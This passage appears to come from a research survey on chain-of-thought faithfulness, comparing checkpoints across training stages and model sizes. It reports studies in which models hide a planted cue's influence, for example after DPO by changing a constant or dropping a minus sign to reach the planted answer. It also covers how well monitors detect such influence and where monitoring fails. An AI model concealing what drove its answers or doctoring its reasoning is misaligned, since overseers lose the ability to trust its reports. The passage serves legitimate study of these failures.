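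From SFT onwards the transcripts are readable, and their style changes at each stage. The SFT checkpoint typically worked out the correct answer, identified the conflict with the metadata, and openly switched to the metadata's answer. One response reads, "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". Dhoot found this pattern in 49% of the SFT transcripts. In another 28%, the model obscured the cue's influence with vague statements such as "it might be Y".

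After DPO, the model no longer expressed doubt openly. In 42% of transcripts it changed a constant or dropped a minus sign to make its calculation produce the planted option. In 63% it reinterpreted the question to make that option correct, and in some it did both. After RLVR, the model drew on the success rate rather than the planted answer in 72% of transcripts, and in 21% it mentioned the planted answer and rejected it. These percentages are rough estimates by Claude, with Dhoot reading transcripts as a check. They can't all describe the same kind of case, since a response that rejects the planted answer hasn't followed it.

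The shift towards the success rate makes the concealment figures harder to interpret. The judge was asked about the planted answer, so it may have counted reasoning as concealment when it inferred an answer from the success rate, even though a reader would see that the metadata played a part. If naming the metadata were enough to count as disclosure, concealment would be roughly 22% after SFT, 25% after DPO and 12% after RLVR, which would make the final checkpoint the most open of the three.

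### Why concealment rose after DPO

The concealment rate can rise even while silent cue-following becomes rarer. With each checkpoint's uncued rate subtracted, the cue changed 19% of answers at SFT, 11% at DPO and 7% at RLVR. If the concealment figures use the same subtraction, multiplying the two gives silent cue-following in about 8%, 6% and 4% of all answers, which leaves open cue-following in 11%, 5% and 3%. DPO therefore more than halved open cue-following but cut silent cue-following by only about a quarter. A monitor would miss fewer cases with the finished model than with the SFT checkpoint, but it would miss a larger proportion of the cases that occurred.

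Dhoot, Hao and Roe also had each checkpoint answer without a chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of answers that the cue changed.

| Checkpoint | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 11 | −8 |
| SFT | 19 | 30 | −11 |
| DPO | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| RLVR | 7 | 19 | −13 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) Reasoning made the model less likely to follow the cue at every stage except DPO, where the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the DPO checkpoint using its reasoning to justify the planted answer. The transcripts are consistent with that explanation, but the table is also consistent with another. With reasoning, the DPO checkpoint followed the cue at a rate between those of the checkpoints before and after it. Without reasoning, it followed the cue unusually rarely, which left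 little for reasoning to correct. Answering without a thinking trace is an unfamiliar format for these models, and the DPO checkpoint may handle it differently.

In the same table, the cue already moved 11% of the base model's answers when it answered without reasoning, which qualifies the researchers' conclusion that SFT essentially creates cue-following. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to a claim in the prompt, and that a professor's opinion already moved those models more than an opinion from a stranger known to be unreliable.

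As a check, Dhoot repeated the experiment on 60 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, sampling each question 10 times. The results were noisier but followed a similar pattern. Cue-following peaked after SFT, while concealment rose with DPO and stayed relatively high.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

A follow rate combines the strength of the cue with the model's confidence in its own answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly, with no chain of thought. If $\hat{a}$ is the model's own answer, $x$ the suggested one, $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion and $p_s$ those with it, then

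$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat{a})}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p_s(\hat{a})}{p_s(x)}.$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose an early checkpoint gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 25%, a gap of log 2, or 0.69. A later checkpoint gives them 90% and 5%, a gap of 2.89. A suggestion with a push of 1.5 on both checkpoints can change the first one's answer but not the second's.

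Across 13 checkpoints from five lineages, post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by about 2 to 20. In OLMo 2, the lead grew at every stage on all four datasets. If Olmo 3 behaves similarly, the fall in its follow rate after SFT may partly reflect firmer answers rather than less reliance on the metadata. Firmer answers should have made cue-following rarer, so they can't explain the rise in follow rate from base to SFT. SFT must have given the planted answer more influence on the model's choice.

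### Predictability in both Olmo 3 branches

In an appendix to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through more of its training stages. They tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models after pretraining, after mid-training, after long-document training (which produces the base model), and after each post-training stage in both the Think and Instruct branches. They measured normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of an observer's prediction errors that the model's explanations remove.

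NSG stayed flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the base model, then rose through post-training in both branches and at both sizes. In the 32-billion-parameter Think branch, it peaked at 34.3% after the extended run of RLVR, close to the 36% that the same researchers measured for Qwen3-32B.

NSG stayed flat until post-training, even though mid-training included thinking traces and instructions and more than doubled the smaller model's mathematics score. This suggests that neither exposure to written reasoning nor greater mathematical ability is enough to make explanations more predictive. However, the NSG questions involve predictions about patients, employees and the like, so mathematical ability may not help much. The base model also answered without a chat template, so the rise at SFT could partly come from the change of format.

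NSG fell only once during post-training, when Ai2 trained the Think-SFT checkpoint further on the Instruct data. The Think and Instruct steps both used SFT, so the same objective raised predictability with one dataset and lowered it with the other. After the Instruct step, the model writes its explanation without a reasoning trace to draw on.

The missing trace may explain the fall in NSG. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) ran the Think checkpoints with an empty thinking block already in place, so that they answered without a trace, and the same control could test this explanation. If Think-SFT's NSG dropped to the Instruct-SFT level without a trace, the missing trace would be enough to explain the fall. If it stayed high, the Instruct data must have changed how the model explains itself. NSG can still improve without a trace, since it rose again during the later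 Instruct stages, even though the DPO stage included measures to shorten responses.

Mayne and colleagues take these results as a sign that post-training may improve faithfulness, but note that the pattern could be specific to Olmo 3. The rise could also come from clearer writing. Comparing against borrowed explanations at each stage would help rule this out.

### Inserted arguments in two 7-billion-parameter families

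Unlike Mayne and colleagues, who found that faithfulness rose, Han and colleagues found that it fell. Their benchmark, RFEval, has 7,186 problems across seven tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and legal decisions. A model scores as faithful when inserting a flawed argument changes its conclusion and its outputs stay consistent. The researchers compared published versions of Olmo 3 7B and of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. Each table cell gives the faithfulness score, followed by the share of problems that qualified for scoring.

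| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
| SFT | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
| RL from the base model | 58.7% (54%) | – |
| SFT, then RL | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

They conclude that SFT largely preserves faithfulness and that adding RLVR can reduce it. For Olmo 3, the SFT comparison uses quite different sets of problems, because only 42% qualified for the base model and 70% for the SFT checkpoint. The evidence on RLVR is stronger, since the qualifying shares are nearly equal and faithfulness fell sharply, by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo 3.

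Olmo 3's fall on RFEval can't be attributed to RLVR alone, because Ai2 applied DPO between SFT and RLVR, and comparing the SFT checkpoint with the finished model spans both stages. The disclosure study found that concealment rose at DPO, and some or all of the fall on RFEval could have happened there too. Testing the published DPO checkpoint would show how much of the fall happened at each stage.

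MiMo's result is more interesting because its four versions include every combination of SFT and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowered the score by 0.6 points when it started from the base model and by 13.7 points when it started from the SFT checkpoint, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the larger drop. The combined training may teach the model to write long, fluent reasoning and then to keep mistakes in that reasoning from affecting its answer.

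The gap between the two reinforcement-learned versions of MiMo also varies by task. On mathematics, the version with SFT scored 7% and the one without it scored 34%. On legal decisions, the version with SFT scored higher, 86% to 78%.

Han and colleagues attribute the fall to the training signal, since RLVR mainly rewards the format and the final answer rather than coherent reasoning. To support this, they applied a reward for reasoning steps, taken from an open reproduction of R1, to the outputs of four distilled R1 models. On average, inconsistent outputs received slightly higher rewards than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63), but this held only for the two smaller models and reversed for the two larger ones. None of the four models was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the test shows only what such a reward could encourage.

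### How these results fit together

The three studies don't contradict one another, because each measures a different behaviour. A single change could produce most of the results. RLVR rewards correct answers, and planted wrong answers and inserted wrong arguments lead the model away from them. Training should therefore make the model rely more on the question and less on anything that conflicts with it. Such a model would follow fewer planted answers, as Olmo 3 did. It would also score lower on RFEval, which gives no credit to a model that spots the flaw and keeps its original conclusion. If it also applied the same criteria more consistently across questions, its explanations would better predict its other answers.

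Xiong and colleagues found some evidence for this account by examining attention in two smaller models during RLVR. Attention is the weight a network gives to earlier tokens, and it is only a rough guide to what determines the output. Checkpoints whose reasoning was more informative to a monitor attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less to the reasoning while writing the answer. Disclosure could therefore improve while the answer came to depend less on the written steps.

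If this account is right, a model's repeated answers to the same question should become more consistent through RLVR, and more of the zero scores on RFEval should come from models that openly reject the inserted argument. Researchers could check both predictions on the published checkpoints. If the zero scores come instead from models that accept the argument in their reasoning but ignore it in their answers without saying so, the loss of faithfulness is real. Across the 12 finished models in their main test, Han and colleagues found that the most common failure was an inconsistent output after the insertion, which favours the explanation that the loss is real.

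The studies also used different sizes of Olmo 3. The disclosure results come from the 32-billion-parameter model and the RFEval results from the 7-billion-parameter one. Only predictability was tested at both sizes. Because no one has run all three tests on the same checkpoints, part of the disagreement may come from model size rather than from the measures.

### Checkpoints within one stage

Checkpoints saved during a single stage allow a dose-response test of whether an effect grows with the amount of training. Between steps 300 and 800 of an RLVR run, the reward, the pool of problems and the prompt format usually stay the same while the model gets more training. An effect that builds up over the run is therefore more likely to come from the training than from something like a new chat template introduced at the start of the stage. Intermediate checkpoints can also show a rise and fall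 that comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss.

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind on a measure close to disclosure. They trained Qwen3-4B and a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters for 800 steps on each of several datasets, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought. At intervals, the researchers planted hints and had another model read the chains to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is

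$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and TNR the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 70% scores 0.56. The table gives the average gains for the two models.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
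| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, as in Anthropic's run with Claude. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the early gain uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps and the later gain starts from that peak. If that checkpoint scored high by chance, this would inflate the early gain and reduce the later one. The pattern is still evidence against a simple effect of capability, which kept rising in most runs after monitorability had levelled off. Every run used the same type of reward, yet the early gain varied almost threefold with the training data, so a dose-response curve reflects both the objective and the data.

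Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a longer public series of checkpoints from Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, which applies reinforcement learning on code directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. They studied memory for information in the prompt rather than faithfulness. Each prompt contains names paired with tasks and some distracting text, and the model must give the task that belongs to one name. With ten pairs, accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps. Each checkpoint had 300 trials, so if the trials were independent, the fall is about twice its standard error.

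They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct task from the model's internal activity. The accuracy of a probe fitted only to the base model fell from 86% to 71% during training, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from not refitting the probe as the model changed. Faithfulness studies face the same risk if they check a judge or a probe at one checkpoint and then use it for the whole series.

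Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that comparisons between public training stages are observational and don't isolate the effect of an individual objective. A series of checkpoints from one stage avoids the changes in data and format between stages, but it has no second objective to compare with. The decline in recall might have come from the reward, from training only on code, or from prolonged further training of any kind. Separating these explanations would require another run from the same base model, with the same number of steps and a different objective or dataset.

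Capability usually changes with the amount of training as well. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) measures accuracy and response length at 19 checkpoints of a coding run from the same Olmo 3 base, up to step 1,950. Step 1,950 had the highest average accuracy of the six main checkpoints, but step 1,500 did better on one of the two coding tests and gave shorter responses on both. Such irregularities can let a researcher choose two checkpoints that are several hundred steps apart but similar in accuracy, and so vary the amount of training while keeping ability nearly constant.

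Researchers can also use a dense series of checkpoints to track individual questions through training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and examines how well earlier checkpoints predict which questions will make a finished model give way under pressure. The same approach could show whether an RLVR checkpoint conceals a cue on the same questions as its SFT parent.

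When a series of checkpoints shows a sudden change, the next step is to restart training from just before it. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that reason in hidden states instead of text. During training, accuracy sometimes rose while the models became less responsive to changes in the reasoning path that a problem required. One of the training methods, COCONUT, replaces written steps with hidden ones in successive transitions. The researchers started new runs from one of these transitions to test whether it caused the drop in responsiveness, and whether continuing to train on the replaced steps would reduce that drop.

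## Comparing training stages at several model sizes

A size-by-stage grid measures every training stage at every available model size. It can show whether a stage affects larger and smaller models in the same way, which following one lineage can't. Comparing stages at one size gives the stage effects, and comparing sizes at one stage gives the size effects. The Olmo 3 appendix in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has such a grid for predictability, with two sizes.

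The smallest useful grid has two sizes and two stages. Three of its four cells are enough to calculate one stage effect and one size effect, but the researcher then has to assume that the two effects simply add:

$$\hat{F}(N_2, S_1) = F(N_2, S_0) + F(N_1, S_1) - F(N_1, S_0).$$

With the invented dependence scores used earlier, this formula predicts 40 + 30 − 20 = 50% for the large RLVR model, which scored 80%. The 30-point difference is the interaction, and finding it requires measuring the fourth cell.

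Two sizes can't show the shape of a trend. If dependence rises and then falls as models grow, a small and a large model on either side of the peak may score the same. The pooled comparisons by Young and by Basu and Chakraborty cover many sizes, but they don't form a grid because model family and training change along with size.

### Size trends at a single stage

Lanham and colleagues tested models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, at a single training stage. All had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The researchers compared each model's answers with and without a chain of thought. On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On six of the tasks, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model.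 Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't make use of a chain of thought, which gave them little or no gain in accuracy. They also warn that base models may rely more on text they have already written, so the results could differ at another training stage.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three open families. The Pythia models showed a similar rise and fall in dependence, with a peak at about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2, dependence was already falling at the smallest size, 7 billion. But some small models tend to pick the same letter whatever the question, so their answers stay the same for a reason that has nothing to do with the reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided one rate by another:

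$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\Pr[\text{same answer with and without a chain}]}{\Pr[\text{same letter after shuffling the options}]}.$$

A higher score means less dependence on the chain. A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always gives the right answer also has a numerator of 1, but it scores about 4. With four options, the right answer keeps its letter in only about a quarter of shuffles, so the denominator is about 1/4.

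After this correction, the $R^2$ between the score and accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.74, and Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure may reflect accuracy more than faithfulness. The formula itself produces part of that correlation. To score well above 1, a model must choose options by their content without needing the chain, and models that can do so are usually more accurate.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, varied both model size and tuning. They gave each model a question with GPT-4's reasoning about it, then the same question with GPT-4's reasoning about a slightly different one. For example, the question might ask whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan while the reasoning compares Poseidon with Neptune. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second, in percentage points, shows how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning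 it reads.

| Model | StrategyQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26.6 | 57.2 |

Tuning had opposite effects in the two 7-billion-parameter pairs. The Chat version of Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, depended on the reasoning much less than its base model, while the instruction-tuned Mistral depended on it more. Paul and colleagues attribute the improvement from 7 to 70 billion parameters to size, but the smaller model is Llama 2 and the larger one is Llama 3, so the pretraining data and recipe also changed. The table has no two models of different sizes with the same training.

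### Xin's grid of ten Qwen3 models

Xin measured dependence in five sizes of Qwen3, testing the base and post-trained versions of each. The test was the box puzzle described earlier, in which a model writes out the arrangement of four letters after each swap. Xin made 300 problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps. Each model attempted all 1,800 problems with written steps, without them, and with one step edited.

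The study's 25 models are the ten from Qwen3, three from Gemma 3, three from Llama 3, eight OLMo 2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B. Xin ran everything on one 16-gigabyte GPU, so Xin also had to compress the larger models to four bits per weight. Compression lowered Qwen3-4B's follows-edit rate from 91% to 87%, so it probably made the larger models look slightly less dependent on their steps than they are.

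In the table, step accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's own chain was correct up to the edit. The next two columns give the follows-edit rate on just those problems.

| Size | Step accuracy, base / post-trained (%) | Follows edit, base (%) | Follows edit, post-trained (%) | Stage effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22 / 23 | 38.9 | 43.5 | +4.6 |
| 1.7B | 53 / 93 | 58.3 | 86.1 | +27.8 |
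| 4B | 97 / 96 | 93.4 | 91.2 | −2.2 |
| 8B | 98 / 89 | 93.4 | 94.1 | +0.7 |
| 14B | 100 / 100 | 97.3 | 99.6 | +2.3 |

Going from the smallest to the largest model adds 58 points among the base models and 56 among the post-trained ones. Post-training adds 7 points on average, mostly from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Size looks far more important partly because the comparison sets one training step against a more than twentyfold range of sizes. Post-training the 1.7-billion base model adds 28 points, while replacing it with the 4-billion base model adds 35. Above 4 billion parameters, neither post-training nor a larger model makes much difference.

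Xin's main evidence that size and post-training act through capability is that step accuracy and the follows-edit rate on all problems had a correlation of 0.99 across all 25 models. Models from different families fit the same pattern. Among the post-trained models, Qwen3-1.7B had a step accuracy of 93% and followed 85% of the edits, Gemma 3 4B had 94% and followed 85%, and Llama 3.1 8B had 85% and followed 73%.

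More accurate models depended more on their reasoning in Xin's data but less in Bentham and colleagues' data. Xin nevertheless says the result confirms Bentham and colleagues' finding that dependence tracks accuracy.

The OLMo 2 checkpoints were meant to show the effect of more pretraining at a fixed size. At 1 billion parameters, step accuracy stayed at or below 1.4% from 0.3 trillion tokens to the final release. At 7 billion parameters, it was about 3% until the final release, which reached 20%. That release also had mid-training with a lot of mathematics, so the rise can't be attributed to the number of tokens. None of the checkpoints reached 50%, the level Xin had set in advance for counting a model as capable, so they provide almost no evidence about dependence. Testing dependence in OLMo 2's smaller base models would require an easier puzzle.

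### Why the correlation is so high

To follow an edit, a model has to carry out all the remaining swaps correctly. Suppose a model relies completely on the written arrangement and gets each swap right with probability $p$. If $r$ swaps remain after the edit, it will follow the edit with probability $p^r$. With ten swaps left, a model that gets 95% of swaps right will follow about 60% of edits, while one that gets 99.5% right will follow about 95%. Both models rely completely on the text, so the difference comes entirely from how accurately they carry out swaps.

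Step accuracy depends on the same skill. If $m$ swaps come before the edit, the chain is correct up to that point with probability $p^m$. When edits are equally likely at every position, the average number of swaps is the same before and after the edit. The two rates should then be nearly equal for any model that relies fully on its text, and they are close in most of the models that could do the puzzle. One would therefore expect a correlation of 0.99 even if dependence were the same in every model.

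Counting only problems with a correct chain up to the edit doesn't solve this, because a model can still make mistakes afterwards. Xin found that the follows-edit rate still rose with size on these problems among the 12 capable models (a rank correlation of 0.80), and took this as evidence that smaller models' answers depend less on their steps. However, the smaller models rarely returned to the correct arrangement after an edit, whereas models tracking the boxes internally would do so. The 0.6-billion base model returned to it in 4% of runs, which is what random guessing among the 24 possible arrangements would produce. In 77% of runs it gave a wrong arrangement that didn't follow the edit, either because it lost track or because the written arrangement had little influence.

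A better control would give each model a correct chain up to the same point and measure how often it finishes correctly. The useful quantity is then

$$\text{relative following} = \frac{\Pr[\text{continues correctly from the edited state}]}{\Pr[\text{continues correctly from the true state}]}.$$

If the 1.7-billion-parameter base model follows 58% of edits and finishes correctly from the true arrangement 60% of the time, it relies almost completely on the text. If it follows the same share of edits but finishes correctly 95% of the time, something other than the text is affecting its answers.

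### Whether post-training matters

Xin's experiment didn't test reinforcement learning, although the paper's title describes reliance on written steps as independent of post-training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models went through the full four-stage process. The stages were, in order, fine-tuning on long chains of thought, reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, training that added the ability to answer without thinking, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

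The Qwen team used distillation for all five sizes in Xin's grid. Each model first imitated the responses of larger Qwen3 models, then wrote its own responses and learned to match a larger model's token probabilities. The second phase resembles RLVR in that the model trains on its own text, but the training signal comes from a teacher model rather than from whether the answer is correct. Xin's stage effect is therefore the effect of distillation, and we can't infer from it what RLVR would have done at any of these sizes.

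Xin also turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the post-trained models wrote their steps in an ordinary response, in the format of the worked examples, without the long trace that reasoning training is meant to improve. Qwen3-32B did go through reinforcement learning, but adding it to the grid wouldn't fill the gap because its base model isn't public. Olmo 3 has the necessary checkpoints at two sizes.

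Measured in odds, post-training had more effect on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 1.7-billion one. At 14 billion parameters, it raised the follows-edit rate by only 2.3 points but cut failures from 2.7% to 0.4%. The odds of following an edit rose sevenfold, from 36 to 1 to about 249 to 1. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rate rose by 28 points, but the odds rose by a factor of 4.4. Xin's 95% confidence intervals for the two 14-billion models, calculated over all problems, don't overlap (96.6% to 98.1% and 99.2% to 99.8%). The difference between these two models is too small to matter in practice on this puzzle, but longer problems would lower the scores and show whether it grows.

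The puzzle is also unusual because its rules are explicit, each step has one right answer, and the prompt shows exactly how to write each step. Post-training might have more influence on tasks where the model has to decide what to write down, such as legal questions or long coding tasks. The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that, with thinking turned off, distillation made little practical difference to how closely Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more followed their written steps on this puzzle.

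### When to control for capability

A capability control compares checkpoints at equal ability on the test task. Whether that is right depends on when the difference in ability arose.

A model's ability before a training stage can confound estimates of that stage's effect. The Qwen team and NVIDIA both used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on their largest models, so among their finished models, those with reinforcement learning were more capable to begin with. If more capable models depend more on their reasoning steps for some other reason, researchers will wrongly attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. Comparing models of equal starting ability removes that error.

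Post-training raised Qwen3-1.7B's follows-edit rate from 38% to 85% over all problems. The base and post-trained versions began with the same weights, so there was no earlier difference in ability to correct for, and the full gain is the total effect of post-training. This includes the part that came through better box-tracking, because ability gained during a training stage is part of that stage's effect. Removing that part leaves the direct effect.

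The same distinction applies to size. Larger models are more capable, and this is usually one of the ways size affects faithfulness. But if the larger model also trained on more tokens, as in Gemma 3, some of its extra ability comes from the data, and a comparison of sizes should try to remove the data's contribution.

Measuring dependence only on the problems each model gets right can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, on which changing a reasoning step changes the answer 20% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it does so 80% of the time. These rates are the same for the SFT and RLVR checkpoints. The SFT checkpoint solves all the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones, so changing a step changes its answer on 18 of the 60 problems it solves, or 30%. The RLVR checkpoint solves all the easy problems and 40 of the hard ones, giving 42 out of 90, or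 47%. Dependence appears to have risen by 17 points, although it hasn't changed on any problem.

Xin's figures have this weakness because the share of problems with a correct chain varies from 22% for the smallest base model to nearly all of them for the largest. But at 1.7 billion parameters, selection can't explain the whole stage effect. The base model's chain was correct up to the edit on about 959 problems and the post-trained model's on about 1,681, so at least 840 problems are in both groups. Even if those 840 included every edit that the base model followed and every one that the post-trained model failed to follow, the post-trained model would still have the higher rate on them, at 72% against 67% for the base model.

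Comparing checkpoints only on shared problems avoids the error in the invented example, but a weak checkpoint may have answered some of the hard ones correctly by luck. On 100 four-option questions, a model that knows 20 answers and guesses the rest will get about 40 right, about 20 of them by luck. Sampling each question many times, as Dhoot, Hao and Roe did for Olmo 3, makes it easier to tell knowledge from luck.

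Paul and colleagues gave every model in their main comparison the same chains from GPT-4, so differences in the ability to write good reasoning couldn't affect the result, though differences in the ability to read it still could. If a model often fails with the correct chain, its accuracy can't drop much further when the chain changes. Another control would therefore be to report each model's accuracy with the correct chain, which would show how much accuracy it had to lose.

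### Tasks that require written steps

Lanham and colleagues found that dependence mostly falls as models grow beyond 13 billion parameters, and Xin found that it rises up to 14 billion. The size ranges differ, but the tasks probably matter more. A large model could answer most of Lanham and colleagues' questions immediately. Their 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% on an easy science test both with and without a chain of thought. In Xin's puzzle, no capable model did better than chance without writing when there were four or more swaps.

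Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why some tasks force a model to write. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a model can do between one readable token and the next. Operations that happen side by side count once, and operations that need each other's results add up. Summing four numbers takes two steps, for example, because a network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For the Gemma 3 family, they calculated these upper bounds:

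| Model | Maximum depth (operations) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times as many layers. Much of a larger model's extra size goes into wider layers, which do more work in parallel but add little to the number of steps it can do in sequence. A large model can therefore do somewhat longer calculations without writing out intermediate steps, but a long enough calculation will still exceed its limit.

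Models seem to fall far short of these bounds. Gemma 3 12B could in principle do 8,754 operations in sequence before writing a token, yet in Xin's test it couldn't reliably track four swaps without writing. Because the bounds only show what an architecture rules out, we need to measure what a particular model can do by its accuracy when it answers without written steps.

Together, these results suggest that, on a given task, dependence on the written steps should rise and then fall as models grow. A very small model can't do the task even with written steps, so changing a step has little systematic effect on its answer. A somewhat larger model can do the task only by writing out the steps, and its answer depends heavily on them. A still larger model can find the answer without them. On harder tasks, dependence should peak at larger model sizes.

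Lanham and colleagues' addition problems fit this account. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning changed the answer less often in larger models and, at any given size, less often on easier sums. Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2, with less clear results. Dependence on reasoning peaked at 13 billion parameters for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, although it should have peaked at a smaller size for the easier sums. But they compared only three sizes, so they could easily have missed a shift.

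Xin's shortest problems may be close to the turning point. With two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Xin expects dependence on such short chains to fall eventually. The published results include separate scores for each number of swaps, so other researchers can check whether this decline has begun.

A training stage can also move the turning point. On two-swap problems, post-training raised accuracy without written steps from 37% to 46% at 4 billion parameters and from 34% to 45% at 8 billion. A stage that improves both written and unwritten calculation could make a model depend more on its written steps in long problems and less in short ones. A grid with only one level of difficulty would show only one of these effects.

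*Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested how early models from the DeepSeek-R1 family settle on an answer. It trained probes to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity as the model reasoned about general-knowledge questions. The probe was accurate almost from the start for the 671-billion-parameter R1, improved only late in the chain for the distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that large models need their reasoning steps less on knowledge questions. But the results for 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were very similar, and the largest jump was between the distilled models and R1, which differ in training objective as well as size.

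### Size trends in disclosure and predictability

Even when a model needs written steps to do a task, the steps may not mention everything that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested a model on a difficult medical diagnosis task that it could not do without a chain of thought. The patient's sex strongly affected the diagnoses, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this. Xin's finding that larger models depend more on their steps therefore doesn't show that they disclose more of what influenced their answers.

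Studies disagree about whether larger models disclose more of what influenced their answers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's explanation was more likely to mention the word when the word had changed the answer. In one case, adding "greyish" to a description of a building changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, but the explanation didn't mention the word. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger models within each family did better on every measure. The sample includes 34 base models and 41 instruction-tuned ones, so many of the models needed to compare training stages across sizes already exist. But inserting one word into a short passage is a much simpler test than planting a hint that a model might have reason to hide.

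Results for predictability were also mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it rose steadily with size in Qwen3 and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The Qwen3 trend can't be attributed to size alone, because the 32-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning and the smaller ones with distillation.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that the effect of training depended on model size. They planted cues in questions and scored how well a monitor detected the cues' influence, using the square root of the measure that Xiong and colleagues used. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35% before counterfactual simulation training. Afterwards the small model scored 61%, a gain of 26 points, and the large one scored 70%, a gain of 35. Comparing only the original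 models would have suggested that size made no difference. Their equal scores may be a coincidence, because the smaller model came from distillation and the larger one from the full four-stage process, so the effects of size and earlier training could have cancelled out.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training them to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence. It used the same data and nearly the same settings at both sizes, with a lower learning rate for the larger model. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, rewarding only the outcome lowered the score for grounding answers in the evidence by 6.4 points in the smaller model and 7.3 in the larger. When the reward also covered the use of evidence, the final scores were 82.6 and 85.1.

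At 14 billion parameters, the two rewards led to scores about 26 points apart, while doubling the model size under the fuller reward added only 2.5 points. The training objective mattered far more than size in this grid, but the test favoured the objective because the sizes differed only by a factor of two and one of the rewards directly targeted the quality being measured. The scores also measure faithfulness to a source rather than faithfulness of reasoning.

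## Branches from one base model, and the confounds of data and compute

A branch design takes one checkpoint, trains two or more copies of it in different ways, and compares the results. A lineage shows only what a developer's stages did in the order the developer chose, whereas with branches a researcher can give one copy RLVR and another SFT from the same weights. If $S$ is the shared checkpoint and $A$ and $B$ are the trained copies, then

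$$F(A) - F(B) = [F(A) - F(S)] - [F(B) - F(S)].$$

Because $F(S)$ cancels, the comparison doesn't need a score for the starting checkpoint. This is useful when $S$ is a base model that can't follow instructions.

The copies share an architecture, a parameter count and everything $S$ had already learned, but they can still differ in training objective, data and compute. The difference between them is an effect of the objective only if the researcher holds data and compute fixed. Developers who publish two branches have usually had aims other than isolating that effect.

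### R1-Zero and R1

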